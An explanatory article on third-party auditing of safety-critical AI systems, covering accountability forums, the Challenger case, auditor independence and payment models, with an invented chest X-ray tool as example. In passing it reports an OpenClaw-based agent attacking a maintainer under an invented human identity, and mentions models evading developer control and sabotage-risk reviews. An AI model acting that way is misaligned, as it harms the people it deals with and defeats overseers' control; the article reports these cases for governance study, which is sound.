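# Third-party auditing of safety-critical AI systems: the role and independence of auditing committees

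## What a third-party audit of a safety-critical AI system is

In a third-party audit of an AI system, outside people with no stake in the result examine the system and the organisation behind it. They compare what they find with stated criteria, which may come from a law, a technical standard or the developer's own published claims, and sign a conclusion that others can rely on. Consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains already undergo this kind of scrutiny. AI systems receive less rigorous scrutiny, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

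### Safety-critical systems

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill, injure or cause other severe harm. The computer scientist John Knight, in *Safety Critical Systems* (2002), listed medical care, commercial aircraft, nuclear power and weapons as the traditional cases. But he counted any system whose failure could lead to consequences that people judge unacceptable, including systems that cause harm indirectly. A long outage of the 911 emergency telephone service will cause injuries or deaths, so the computers behind it are safety-critical. A compiler, the program that turns source code into running software, is also safety-critical when engineers use it to build a safety-critical product.

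When a system is labelled safety-critical, its engineers must meet special requirements for how they develop and verify it and what evidence of reliability they produce before deployment, according to *Safety Critical*, a topic page from the engineers' association IEEE.

AI with a direct safety function fits the definition easily. When software steers a car or reads a scan, an error can directly harm the passenger or patient. The case is less obvious for frontier models, which Brundage and colleagues define as general-purpose models no more than a year behind the state of the art, because most uses of them endanger nobody. They count as safety-critical because of the worst they could do. California's Senate Bill 53, recorded in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will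 materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

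A second reason, based on Knight's point about compilers, is that a fault in a frontier model can pass into all the products other companies build on it, some of which are for hospitals. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of one of these companies is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

The word "failure" is used somewhat loosely here, because a model that helps a user make a weapon may be doing exactly what the user asked. In that case, the safeguard that should have stopped the model has failed. It is also difficult to call a general-purpose model high-risk apart from any particular use, as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration acknowledged in *AI System Evaluations* (2024).

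### An invented example: the chest X-ray tool

An invented example of the simpler kind is a tool, sold to hospitals, that checks chest X-rays for signs of a collapsed lung. It moves suspicious images to the top of the reading list so that a radiologist sees them sooner, but it makes no diagnosis. Its users are the radiologists and the emergency and intensive-care staff who act on their reports. The maker states that the tool is for frontal images of adult patients, taken on a fixed or bedside scanner. The main requirement is to flag at least 90% of collapsed lungs. The tool is safety-critical because staff come to trust the order of the list, so a case it misses waits in the ordinary queue, and the patient can die before a radiologist reads the image.

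### First, second and third parties

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines an audit in its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) as a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far it shows that the auditee fulfils the audit criteria. Audits are usually classified by who makes this judgement.

In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself or has someone do so on its behalf. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, count the work of many corporate AI ethics teams as first-party auditing. In a second-party audit, the auditor has an interest in the organisation, usually as a customer. For example, a public agency might check a facial recognition product for bias before buying it. In a third-party audit, the auditor is an independent body. Raji and colleagues give the example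 of US Food and Drug Administration officials reviewing a medical AI tool before it enters the market.

The maker's quality department, a hospital about to sign a contract, and an outside audit firm could all run the same test of the hypothetical X-ray tool on the same images, and might well get the same results. A patient or a second hospital would still have more reason to believe the audit firm, provided the firm had nothing to gain from the tool passing.

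That proviso causes most of the disagreement about labels. Some people would call an audit third-party even if the company hires and pays the consultant who does it, while others would say the payment means it is not external oversight at all. Under ISO's wording, an audit done on behalf of the organisation itself is internal, whoever carries it out. Raji and colleagues sensibly conclude that the label matters less than who selects and pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, and whether the findings are published. They cite a consultancy's audit of HireVue, a maker of hiring software, in which HireVue controlled publication and accounts of the result conflicted.

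Writers also disagree about whether uninvited investigations count as audits. Journalists and academics have exposed serious faults in AI products without any invitation from the companies, but Raji and colleagues note that this work is not conventionally considered auditing. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) does apply the term to one such investigation, the news organisation ProPublica's study of racial bias in COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending.

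### Audit, evaluation, certification and investigation

A model evaluation measures how a model performs on a set of tests. In April 2026, for example, the testing organisation SecureBio spent eight days running its biology and biosecurity tests on two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The results show only how those versions performed on those tests. An auditor may also have to examine whether the company's safeguards work and whether its managers followed their own policy when they released the model. Brundage and colleagues therefore treat evaluation as one of two parts of an audit. The other is verification, by which they mean checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training.

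Certification ends in a decision about whether a product passes. Under the EU's AI Act, according to Verma and colleagues, a notified body (an independent organisation that an EU state has designated to do such assessments) may have to assess a high-risk system such as diagnostic software. Its staff examine the technical documentation and risk management and carry out tests, and the product must bear the CE mark before it goes on sale. An audit often supplies the evidence for a certificate, and ISO lists certification audits as third-party audits. But a certificate shows only that the product passed, while an audit report can also state by how much, on what evidence, and what the auditors did not examine.

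An accident investigation starts from harm that has already happened and works backwards to the cause, as the US National Transportation Safety Board does for crashes of self-driving cars. Investigators need no criteria at the outset, but what they learn often becomes a criterion for later audits, so it is important that they draw the right lesson. Knight thinks the board that investigated the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter did not. The spacecraft was lost because part of the ground software used the wrong units, and the board recommended that the team behind the next spacecraft, the Mars Polar Lander, check its units. Knight objected that the underlying cause was an unchecked assumption, and that such assumptions could be about things other than units.

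### The parties and the lines of reporting

Five parties take part in a full arrangement:

- The auditee is the organisation whose system and practices the auditors examine. For the invented X-ray tool it is the maker. Its managers supply the evidence and must respond to the findings.
- The audit team consists of the outside people who examine the system and sign the report. Under ISO's guidelines technical experts may support the team without acting as auditors, as a radiologist might here. The team reports to the auditing committee.
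- The auditing committee is a group independent of those who build and run the system. It oversees the audit, receives the findings and checks that the managers act on them.
- The regulator is a public authority with legal power over the auditee. It may receive the report as well, as state officials in Illinois will under a law described in National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.
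- The accreditation body formally recognises auditors as competent and impartial. The audit firm answers to it for the quality of its work; the auditee does not.

ISO also uses the term "audit client" for whoever requests the audit. The client can be a regulator, a customer or the auditee.

"Auditing committee" can mean two things, and people who discuss AI oversight do not always say which they mean. Often it means a committee of the audited company's own board of directors. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the companies that signed the White House Accord in September 2026 endorsed this kind of committee. The term can also mean a panel of experts from outside the company. For the invented tool, the panel might consist of two radiologists from hospitals that do not use it, a statistician and someone who represents patients.

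A board committee has more power than an outside panel but less independence. Directors can give orders to managers and demand internal documents. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the company's releases, twice formally requested the delay of a model, according to trial testimony quoted by the advocacy site Not For Private Gain (2026). But directors also owe duties to the company, and a delay costs the company money, so they may be slow to find fault with a product it depends on. Members of an outside panel owe no such duties and can speak more freely, but unless a contract or law gives them the power to compel the company, it can easily ignore their advice.

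### Input criteria and technical requirements

Input criteria are the conditions that data must meet for the system's tested performance to hold. For conventional software, a programmer can usually write them down from the design. For example, a program for an insulin pump accepts only glucose readings in certain units and within a certain range. A trained model has no such built-in limits, because its developers fit it to example data. Unless they add a separate check, it will produce an output for almost any image of the right size, including a child's chest or a side view. Its performance on an image depends on how closely the image resembles the examples, which nobody can determine by inspecting the file. The stated inputs of the invented tool therefore only approximate the range of images on which it performs as tested. An adult's frontal image from a make of bedside scanner absent from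 the training data meets every stated condition, but the tool may still do badly on it. Good records of the data would help to define that range more precisely, but Verma and colleagues report that AI developers often regard such documentation as optional and time-consuming.

Technical requirements are testable statements of what the system must do, how well, and how it must behave when it fails. They cause problems even in conventional software. Knight describes the computer system that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain, which had a target of no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. The software had over 70,000 lines, and the system passed only 48% of its test cases; for many of the others, the testers could not determine whether it had passed. Requirements are harder to write for a trained model, because developers tend to train models for tasks whose rules they cannot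 write out. No one can specify, pixel by pixel, what a collapsed lung looks like, so the maker of the invented tool specifies a detection rate instead. A rate of 90% is meaningful only for a stated population of patients and a stated way of deciding which of them really had a collapsed lung. A tool that flagged every image would reach 100% but be useless, so the requirements must also limit false alarms, and they need a rule for images that the tool cannot process. When the tool misses a case, its engineers cannot point to a faulty line of code, and Verma and colleagues count this opacity among the main technical barriers to auditing AI. A frontier model has no fixed list of tasks, and many of its requirements concern things it must never do. Testers can find violations of these requirements but cannot prove by testing that none exist.

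### Origin of the idea in AI

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) made an early proposal for third-party auditing of AI in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. AI companies had by then announced many ethics principles that outsiders could not check. The companies also had justifiable reasons to keep details private, including trade secrets, personal data and the danger of misuse. Brundage and colleagues argued that an outside auditor with privileged and secured access could check a company's claims without exposing what it needed to protect. They gave autonomous vehicles and medical AI as examples of safety-critical systems that auditors could examine.

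The 2020 report did not settle who should conduct audits, but it described four possible forms: an independent body with government-backed powers to police and punish, auditing wholly within government, auditing by private expert organisations, and internal auditing followed by publication of some of the results. It acknowledged that there were no established techniques for auditing AI, that licensing auditors might not work in so varied a field, and that someone would have to pay for the audits. It recommended only a task force to research how to conduct and fund them.

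When NTIA asked for public comment, respondents disagreed over whether independent audits were possible before there were agreed criteria for every aspect of a system. Some warned of rote checklists and "audit-washing", the use of weak audits to make a system look better than it is. In 2024 NTIA answered that audits should at least be able to validate claims about performance, limitations and governance controls. This addresses part of the objection, since a developer's own claims can serve as the criteria where no standard exists, but it also makes an audit easy to pass for a developer who claims little.

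In January 2026 Miles Brundage, lead author of the 2020 report and a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched a nonprofit institute to promote independent audits (The Decoder, *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*). *Frontier AI Auditing* appeared alongside it. In that paper, Brundage and colleagues proposed audits that examine the whole company and give auditors deep access to non-public information. They wrote that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist, but they counted the evaluator METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

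By December 2026, OpenAI had signed agreements to give four outside evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) deep access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Regular audits of whole frontier companies had not yet begun, but CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the six signatories of the White House Accord had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of that month.

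## How administrative and professional accountability differ

Hiring an auditor leaves open whom a company must answer to for the auditor's findings, and what can happen to it if its answer is poor. Political scientists study these questions as accountability. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines the term in a way that many writers on AI have since adopted, and distinguishes five types by who does the judging. The two that matter most for audits are administrative accountability, which means answering to outside supervisors such as audit offices, inspectorates and regulators, and professional accountability, which means answering to peers under the standards and discipline of a profession.

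### Bovens's definition and his five types

Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum to which the actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens had EU officials and agencies in mind. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) adapted the definition to machine learning by drawing four questions from it: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances.

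Scholars disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some thought it enough for the actor to report and debate. Bovens included consequences because an actor who cannot face any sanction is only providing information. The forum need not punish anyone or have the power to do so itself. Many audit offices, for example, can expose mismanagement but cannot correct it, so they depend on parliament to press a minister, who then presses the agency. Consequences can also be informal, such as bad publicity that ends a career.

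Under this definition, openness alone does not make a company accountable. The maker of the hypothetical X-ray tool could publish its detection rate every month, but it would not be accountable unless a particular body could ask how it had calculated the figure and act on an unsatisfactory answer.

The five types differ in their forum:

- Political accountability runs back along the chain of delegation, from civil servants to ministers, from ministers to parliament, and from parliament to voters.
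- In legal accountability the forum is a court. Bovens considers this the least ambiguous type, because judges apply detailed legal standards.
- Administrative accountability involves independent outside supervisors, who carry out regular financial and administrative checks, often under a specific statute.
- The forum in professional accountability is a professional association or disciplinary tribunal, which enforces a code that binds every member.
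- Social accountability is owed to clients, interest groups and the public. It is usually voluntary, and these groups often lack any power to judge or sanction.

An organisation may have to answer to several forums at once, each with its own criteria. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. A hospital could satisfy an inspector who checks its records of the X-ray tool but not a panel of radiologists who look at how its doctors use the tool.

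### The two types compared

| | Administrative accountability | Professional accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | Audit offices, inspectorates, regulators | Peer reviewers, professional associations, disciplinary tribunals |
| Standards | Statutes and other norms that outsiders prescribe | Codes and accepted practice that the profession sets for itself |
| Evidence | Records, test results, figures from many cases | A close account of one person's decisions, read by people who do the same work |
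| Who answers | Usually the organisation | Usually the individual |
| Sanctions | Orders, fines, loss of approval, or a critical report for others to act on | Reprimand, retraining, suspension, loss of the right to practise |
| What it tends to miss | Bad judgement that breaks no rule | Faults in the organisation or product, and errors that the whole profession shares |

The forums also differ in power. Bovens points out that most audit offices and inspectorates have few means of forcing a public body to comply. They get informal power from reporting to a minister or parliament, an arrangement he calls diagonal accountability. A medical tribunal, by contrast, can compel a doctor to appear. Many product regulators are an exception among administrative forums because they can take a product off the market.

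Deciding who should answer for a bad result is difficult because outsiders often cannot tell who in an organisation contributed what. This is known as the problem of many hands. Administrative forums often avoid it by treating the organisation as a single actor, while professional forums examine individual conduct. After a medical error, for example, a tribunal tries to establish how far the doctor's own performance met the standard. Bovens considers this approach morally more adequate, since people cannot hide behind the organisation and are not blamed for the acts of others.

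Accountability works only if someone can trace each person's contribution, which is often difficult in machine learning. Cooper and colleagues add that developers may describe errors as unavoidable "bugs", which makes it hard to tell an accident from faulty work. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) examines an extreme case, in which an agent built on the open-source system OpenClaw attacked the maintainer of a software project after the project rejected its code. The agent used an invented human identity and its operator could not be identified, so nobody could be held accountable.

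The last row of the table concerns expertise. An inspector usually knows less about the work than the people who do it, and so tends to check whether they followed the procedure. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) describes the same habit in American courts that review expert agencies' decisions. Justice John Paul Stevens, deliberating on the technical air-pollution case *Chevron*, admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Courts and legislators came to require records and stated reasons instead, and these requirements accumulated. A recent revision of the US standard for fine particles in the air took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page preamble to change one number. Caputo writes about government, but someone inspecting an AI company is in a similar position, because checking that the company held a risk meeting is much easier than checking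 that the meeting reached the right conclusion.

Professional peers can judge the conclusion itself. But they had the same training and may make the same assumptions, and outsiders cannot easily tell when they are being lenient.

### Romzek and Dubnick on the Challenger disaster

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. A rubber O-ring seal in one of its booster rockets had failed in unusually cold weather. A presidential commission led by William Rogers concentrated on technical and managerial causes. In *Accountability in the Public Sector*, Romzek and Dubnick (1987) called this too narrow and argued that the accident resulted partly from how NASA had tried to meet the expectations of many outsiders.

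Romzek and Dubnick classified accountability by whether people inside or outside an agency control what is expected of it, and by how tightly they do so. Under bureaucratic accountability, superiors inside the agency control it closely through orders and rules. Under professional accountability, they defer to the judgement of the agency's experts. Under legal accountability, outsiders control the agency closely. Under political accountability, the agency responds to outside constituencies, such as Congress, that control it more loosely.

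NASA in the 1960s relied heavily on professional accountability. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), used Romzek and Dubnick's terms to describe how this changed. During the Apollo programme, NASA did most technical work itself, and even its top administrators stayed involved in it. Then the Vietnam War strained the federal budget and support for space flight weakened. NASA won approval for the shuttle by presenting it as a reusable vehicle that would fly many times a year and largely pay for itself, and its engineers then had to meet cost and schedule demands. In the 1980s the agency also contracted out much more work, which required many new rules, and many NASA engineers spent their time supervising contractors and filling in paperwork.

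Romzek and Dubnick considered these demands legitimate. Congress was entitled to ask what the shuttle cost, for instance. But they held that trying to meet political and bureaucratic demands had distracted NASA from its strength, its professional standards. They also warned that the reforms after the accident continued this trend and were as likely to worsen NASA's difficulties as to improve its performance.

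Events on the night before the launch fit this account quite well. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the boosters, recommended against launching in the cold. NASA managers, surprised by this when the schedule mattered so much, challenged them harshly in a teleconference between three sites. Thiokol's managers then left the line to confer, overruled their engineers and came back with a recommendation to fly. The other two sites did not know that the engineers still objected. One of the objectors wrote on the Online Ethics Center website that all the engineers who spoke out had kept to their normal chain of command. They had no other forum to go to. After the disaster, Roger Boisjoly wrote in *Accountability* that there had been "zero accountability to date", and he sued both Thiokol and NASA.

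### How far the case carries

Vaughan's account, based on interviews and an archive of more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents, is less favourable to the professions. She found that the managers had broken no NASA rules. Over nearly ten years, engineers and managers had together come to accept damage to the boosters as normal. Each time they found damage, they analysed it, identified a local cause and recommended flying again. They did so partly because of beliefs that came from engineering itself, including that trade-offs between cost and safety are routine and that numbers are preferable to intuition.

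On the night before the Challenger launch, NASA managers rejected the Thiokol engineers' argument against launching because it fell short of the agency's usual quantitative rigour. The engineers had prepared their charts in a hurry, and the charts contained errors. After the accident, two investigators, neither of them an engineer, plotted temperature against booster damage for all the earlier launches and found a clear correlation. The work group had the data but had never drawn that chart. Deferring to the engineers' recommendation would have stopped the launch, whereas strictly applying their profession's standard of proof helped it go ahead. Both count as professional accountability, but Romzek and Dubnick's argument supports deference to the engineers more than strict application of the standard.

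The loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 seems consistent with their warning about the reforms, but it is an imperfect test because NASA never fully tried the reform most relevant to independent oversight. Foam had broken off the fuel tank and struck the vehicle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) noted that one kind of foam loss had occurred on 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence, and that NASA had again failed to see the trend. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that the Rogers Commission had asked for a safety office with independent funding and direct authority over all of NASA's safety staff. The office NASA created lacked that authority, and safety staff at the various centres still got their money from the activities they oversaw.

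Romzek and Dubnick's choice of accident also introduces a selection problem. They studied the Challenger accident, which followed the decline of professional control at NASA, but the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts on the launch pad in 1967, at the height of the period they admired. One agency's history is not enough to determine which arrangement is safer on average.

Romzek and Dubnick use "bureaucratic" accountability to mean control by superiors within a hierarchy, whereas Bovens uses "administrative" accountability to mean supervision from outside. Romzek and Dubnick's criticism of NASA's chain of command is therefore not an argument against inspectors or third-party auditors.

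Vaughan found that an external safety panel, though independent of NASA, inspected the agency only at intervals and seldom heard of a problem unless NASA's engineers had already classified it as serious. NASA also held formal reviews before each launch, in which people from outside the work group challenged its analysis, but even these reviewers could test only what the group presented. The shuttle had 60 million parts, and they had to rely on briefings. An independent auditor who sees only material selected by developers would be in much the same position.

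### Should AI developers need a licence?

A doctor who falls far enough below the profession's standard can lose the right to practise. *The Engineer's Dilemma* (2025), a review of machine learning in construction, notes that licensing boards in many regions also enforce codes of ethics and technical standards for engineers. In Britain an engineer can lose the title of chartered engineer. Most machine-learning developers and AI auditors answer to no comparable body. They can consult codes such as the British Computer Society's code of conduct and *Ethically Aligned Design*, a 2016 report from IEEE, both described in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But a developer who leaves these organisations, or never joined them, can still build medical software.

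*Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (2023) proposes a new profession for AI governance. Legislators would create a protected title and a regulatory body, which would decide what education members need and which tasks only they may perform. Members would carry indemnity insurance and could be taken to court for breaching their duties, or lose the right to work in the role. Governments could create demand by at first requiring a member of the profession in all their AI purchases.

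The main attraction of professional accountability is that it would give individuals inside the company a personal reason to refuse to release an unsafe tool. An engineer under pressure to approve one could reply that signing would end their career, and a manager would find it harder to replace them with someone who would sign. A profession could also develop standards for matters that are too technical or change too quickly for statute. There seems to be a need for this, since Nguyen and colleagues found in 27 interviews with AI professionals a lack of awareness of accountability standards, or of contact with them. The academic literature they reviewed had not described this problem.

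A tribunal can judge a radiologist because radiologists broadly agree on what a competent reading involves. AI developers agree much less about what competent testing of a model involves, so a licensing body might enforce arbitrary rules or none. Responsibility is also hard to assign, because dozens of people may shape one model, and it may depend on software and data from outside the company. Discipline could then fall on whoever signed the form. Vaughan argues that, in organisations generally, punishing or retraining the responsible individuals is appropriate but incomplete, because the conditions that led them to act as they did remain. Licensing also restricts who may do the work, which raises its cost, and it can let established firms shape the entry requirements to suit themselves.

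These objections apply more strongly to licensing everyone who writes machine-learning code than to requiring a qualified person to sign for a particular safety-critical use, or for an audit of it. Existing professions could supply some of these people. *The Engineer's Dilemma* suggests that engineering boards could require or recommend training in machine learning and its pitfalls, and that legislators might later adopt guidelines the boards agree on. The boards would still have no authority over a developer who is not legally an engineer.

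### One missed case before two forums

Suppose a man comes to an emergency department at night with chest pain, and staff X-ray him at his bedside. The hypothetical tool does not flag the image, which waits in the ordinary queue for five hours. The man dies of a collapsed lung before a radiologist opens the image. The hospital reports the death to the device regulator and refers it to medical peer review.

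The regulator would investigate the product, asking whether the image met the stated input criteria, whether the tool still detects at least 90% of collapsed lungs, whether other hospitals have reported similar cases, and whether the maker's instructions warned users that an unflagged image might still be urgent. Depending on the country's law, it could order the maker to correct the tool, warn customers or withdraw the tool from the market.

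The peer reviewers look at the people who treated the patient. They would ask whether the emergency doctor looked at the image personally, whether the symptoms should have prompted a call to the radiologist, and whether the radiologist worked through the list as a competent colleague would have. They might recommend retraining or supervision and, in a serious case, refer a doctor to the tribunal that can suspend or remove a licence, but they have no authority over the maker.

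Both forums may well find nothing wrong. A tool that meets its 90% requirement still misses up to one collapsed lung in ten, so one miss does not show that it is defective. A tool that detected 80% would be only twice as likely to miss a given case as one that detected 90%, so the regulator would need many more cases to tell them apart. The radiologist read the images in the order the hospital had told them to follow.

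Several decisions that contributed to the death would then escape both reviews. An engineer at the maker set the score above which the tool flags an image, accepting more missed cases in return for fewer false alarms. The engineer has no licence and answers to no professional tribunal, and the regulator deals with the company. A hospital manager cut the number of radiologists on the night shift, expecting the tool to find the urgent cases, and set no maximum waiting time for the rest. Staffing falls outside the regulator's review of the device, and the manager may not be a doctor subject to professional review. Information can also get lost because peer reviews are often confidential. If five hospitals each review one such death, the regulator may never learn that there were five.

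A third-party audit could examine both the maker's choice of threshold and how hospitals rely on the list. The auditors could also collect missed cases from several hospitals and calculate a detection rate.

### The auditor's position, and audits without a forum

The auditor in this example provides administrative accountability. The audit team obtains information from the maker, asks it questions and reaches a judgement, but leaves the consequences to others, such as the auditing committee, the regulator or the hospitals that buy the tool. The auditor should also answer to other auditors for the quality of the work, although arrangements for registering and disciplining AI auditors are still rudimentary.

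An auditor's administrative and professional accountability can conflict. The auditor is administratively accountable for applying the criteria that a law or contract sets, but as a professional should object if those criteria are too weak. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of software that analyses DNA evidence, examines how an audit can arguably comply with a standard and still fail to achieve what the standard's creators intended. Such an audit can lend credibility to a poor system, and an auditor who answers only for compliance has little reason to mention the problem.

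A more basic objection is that even an excellent audit produces no accountability if nobody who receives it can act on it. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* places the evaluation within a larger process in which the audited organisation faces consequences or must act on the results. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) warns of audit-washing for this reason, but also gives an example of a forum using its legal powers, in which the UK Information Commissioner's Office fined TikTok for improper use of children's data.

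New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, provides some evidence for the objection. It requires employers to commission bias audits of automated hiring tools and publish a summary. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Wright and colleagues examined the results in 2024 and found that few employers had published summaries, and that the summaries they found varied widely in method. The legal duty to commission an audit did not by itself ensure that outsiders could read or compare the results.

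Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *A relationship and not a thing*, argue that even a forum with power is not enough. They expect the regulator's judgements to drift towards the developer's priorities if only the regulator and developer take part, particularly when developers do much of the oversight themselves. They want the public to have the right to see the documents and to challenge the regulator in court, as people can with environmental impact assessments. A patients' group might then be able to contest a decision to leave the X-ray tool on the market.

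However, some audits have led to change without a formal forum. In the 2018 Gender Shades study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face-analysis software from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ on a diverse set of faces. They had no power over the companies, but Verma and colleagues credit such outside scrutiny with making the systems fairer. Bovens describes a similar effect in Dutch and British schools, whose inspection reports appear online. There was little evidence that many parents acted on the detailed reports, yet head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public.

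Publicity can therefore partly replace formal sanctions, but only if the findings are public and the organisation cares about its reputation with the people who read them. A confidential audit of the X-ray tool that went only to the maker would meet neither condition. Hospitals could partly make up for this in their contracts by requiring the maker to send them the full report and reserving the right to switch off the tool after an adverse opinion.

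## Appointing an independent auditor

A hospital or regulator can rely on an audit report only if the auditor had no reason to soften it. Auditors might soften a report because the audited organization pays them or because they hope to work there later. The auditing committee is well suited to check for such ties, since the managers whose work is being audited have an interest in choosing a lenient auditor.

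### The parts of independence

An audit firm that owns no shares in the auditee can still depend on it in other ways. Each row below covers one kind of dependence, with a question to ask and a document that would help confirm the answer.

| Part | Question to ask | Document to request |
|---|---|---|
| Financial ties | Does the audit firm or anyone on the team own part of the auditee, or sell it anything besides audits? Does the auditee own part of the firm? | Signed declarations of holdings, and a list of all payments between the two organisations in the past three years |
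| Employment ties | Has anyone on the team recently worked for the auditee, or discussed a job there? | Dated CVs, and a written undertaking about future employment |
| Review of one's own work | Did the firm help to design, test or document anything it will now examine? | A list of the firm's earlier projects for the auditee, with the reports it delivered |
| Control over scope and method | Who decides which versions, data and tests the audit covers, and can the auditee refuse? | The contract and audit plan, with a record of every change the auditee requested |
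| Control over publication | Can the auditee edit, delay or withhold the report? | The contract's clauses on confidentiality, corrections and publication |
| Dependence on repeat business | How much of the firm's income comes from the auditee, and who decides whether to hire it again? | The firm's fee income by client, and the terms for renewal and dismissal |

An AI auditor can depend financially on a developer without receiving money from it. A company that evaluates frontier models needs access to unreleased models to stay in business, and the developer can withdraw that access. Free computing credits create a similar dependence. A declaration of interests that lists only shares and fees would omit both.

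Suppose the maker of the hypothetical X-ray tool proposes an audit firm that owns none of its shares and employs none of its former staff. The firm's list of earlier projects shows that it once advised the maker on how to decide which test patients really had a collapsed lung. The tool's 90% detection rate depends on that method, so the firm would be auditing its own advice. A radiologist on the audit team works at a hospital that gets the tool free, and the draft contract lets the maker "correct factual errors" in the report without recording the changes. None of this proves that the firm would be dishonest, but the committee could have another firm check the method, replace the radiologist, and require the report to print each correction beside the original wording.

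An auditor can remove some ties to a developer more easily than others, for example by selling its shares in the developer or dropping a team member who used to work there. A developer's control over scope or publication does more damage, because even an auditor with no other ties cannot report on a model that the developer would not let it test, or warn anyone if the developer can withhold the report.

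Strict independence rules can also make it harder to find qualified auditors. Few people know how to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, and many of them have worked for a developer or would like to. Excluding them all might leave auditors who are impartial but easy to mislead. It could also cause delays while the committee looked for replacements, which is a problem when outside testers may have only days before a release. SecureBio, for example, had eight days with GPT-5.5. As a compromise, the committee could require a cooling-off period of a year or two, or bring in former employees as technical experts rather than auditors. The second option works only if the auditors understand enough to notice when an expert is excusing a former colleague's mistake.

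### Who chooses and who pays

In most markets for third-party audits, the audited firm chooses the auditor, pays it and receives its report. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the resulting conflict between reporting the truth and reporting what benefits the client. It cites a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two credit agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies appeared to have more business at stake.

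Letting the auditee choose its auditor has advantages. It needs no new law or public budget. A developer can quickly find a firm with the right skills, and may share more with a firm it trusts to keep secrets. The White House Accord seems to follow this model for frontier AI. Its signatories must hire an external auditor, but Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method.

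A regulator could instead appoint the auditor or use its own staff, so that the company could not dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome finding. But public bodies often cannot match the salaries of AI companies, and following their purchasing rules can take months. A regulator may also be slow to admit that an auditor it chose did poor work. As a compromise, the regulator could approve a list of firms and let the company choose from it. A New York bill described in Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits* would do this from 2029. That would exclude incompetent firms, though a company could still look for the most lenient one on the list.

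Under a pooled fund, every company in the industry pays a levy, and an independent body uses the money to hire auditors and assign them to companies. No auditor depends on a particular client for its fee. However, the body may assign an auditor that knows little about the product, and a flat fee may be too low for a difficult audit. If the industry has only five or six companies, each supplies a large share of the fund and may expect a say in how it is run.

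An insurer has a different reason to want an accurate audit, because it loses money if it underestimates the risk. American fire insurers supported the early work of Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in the 1890s. A company that insured the maker of the hypothetical X-ray tool would want to know how many collapsed lungs the tool misses, since bereaved families may sue. But an insurer has little financial reason to care about losses beyond those it has agreed to cover, and the damage from a mass-casualty attack that a frontier model helped to cause could far exceed the limit of any policy. An insurer also has no particular reason to publish what it learns, and if it competes for customers, it may not want to demand a tougher audit than its rivals do.

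Who pays the auditor probably matters less than who chooses, rewards and dismisses them. An auditee can fund an honest audit if someone else appoints the auditor and sets the fee. A field experiment in India tested a version of this idea.

### The Gujarat experiment

The High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced third-party environmental audits in 1996 because it thought government inspections were failing to enforce pollution standards. Auditors visit a plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measure its pollution, and send a report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

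The safeguards were strict on paper. The board recertified each four-person team every two years, a team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. A plant that filed no report risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

But the plants hired and paid the auditors, and hardly anyone checked their work. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). Plants that disclosed a payment paid about 24,000 rupees on average. At most plants this was less than the estimated cost of taking and analysing all the readings, so auditors often skipped some and presumably made up the figures. The board considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a formal review.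 Industry then sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished because the board did not follow them up.

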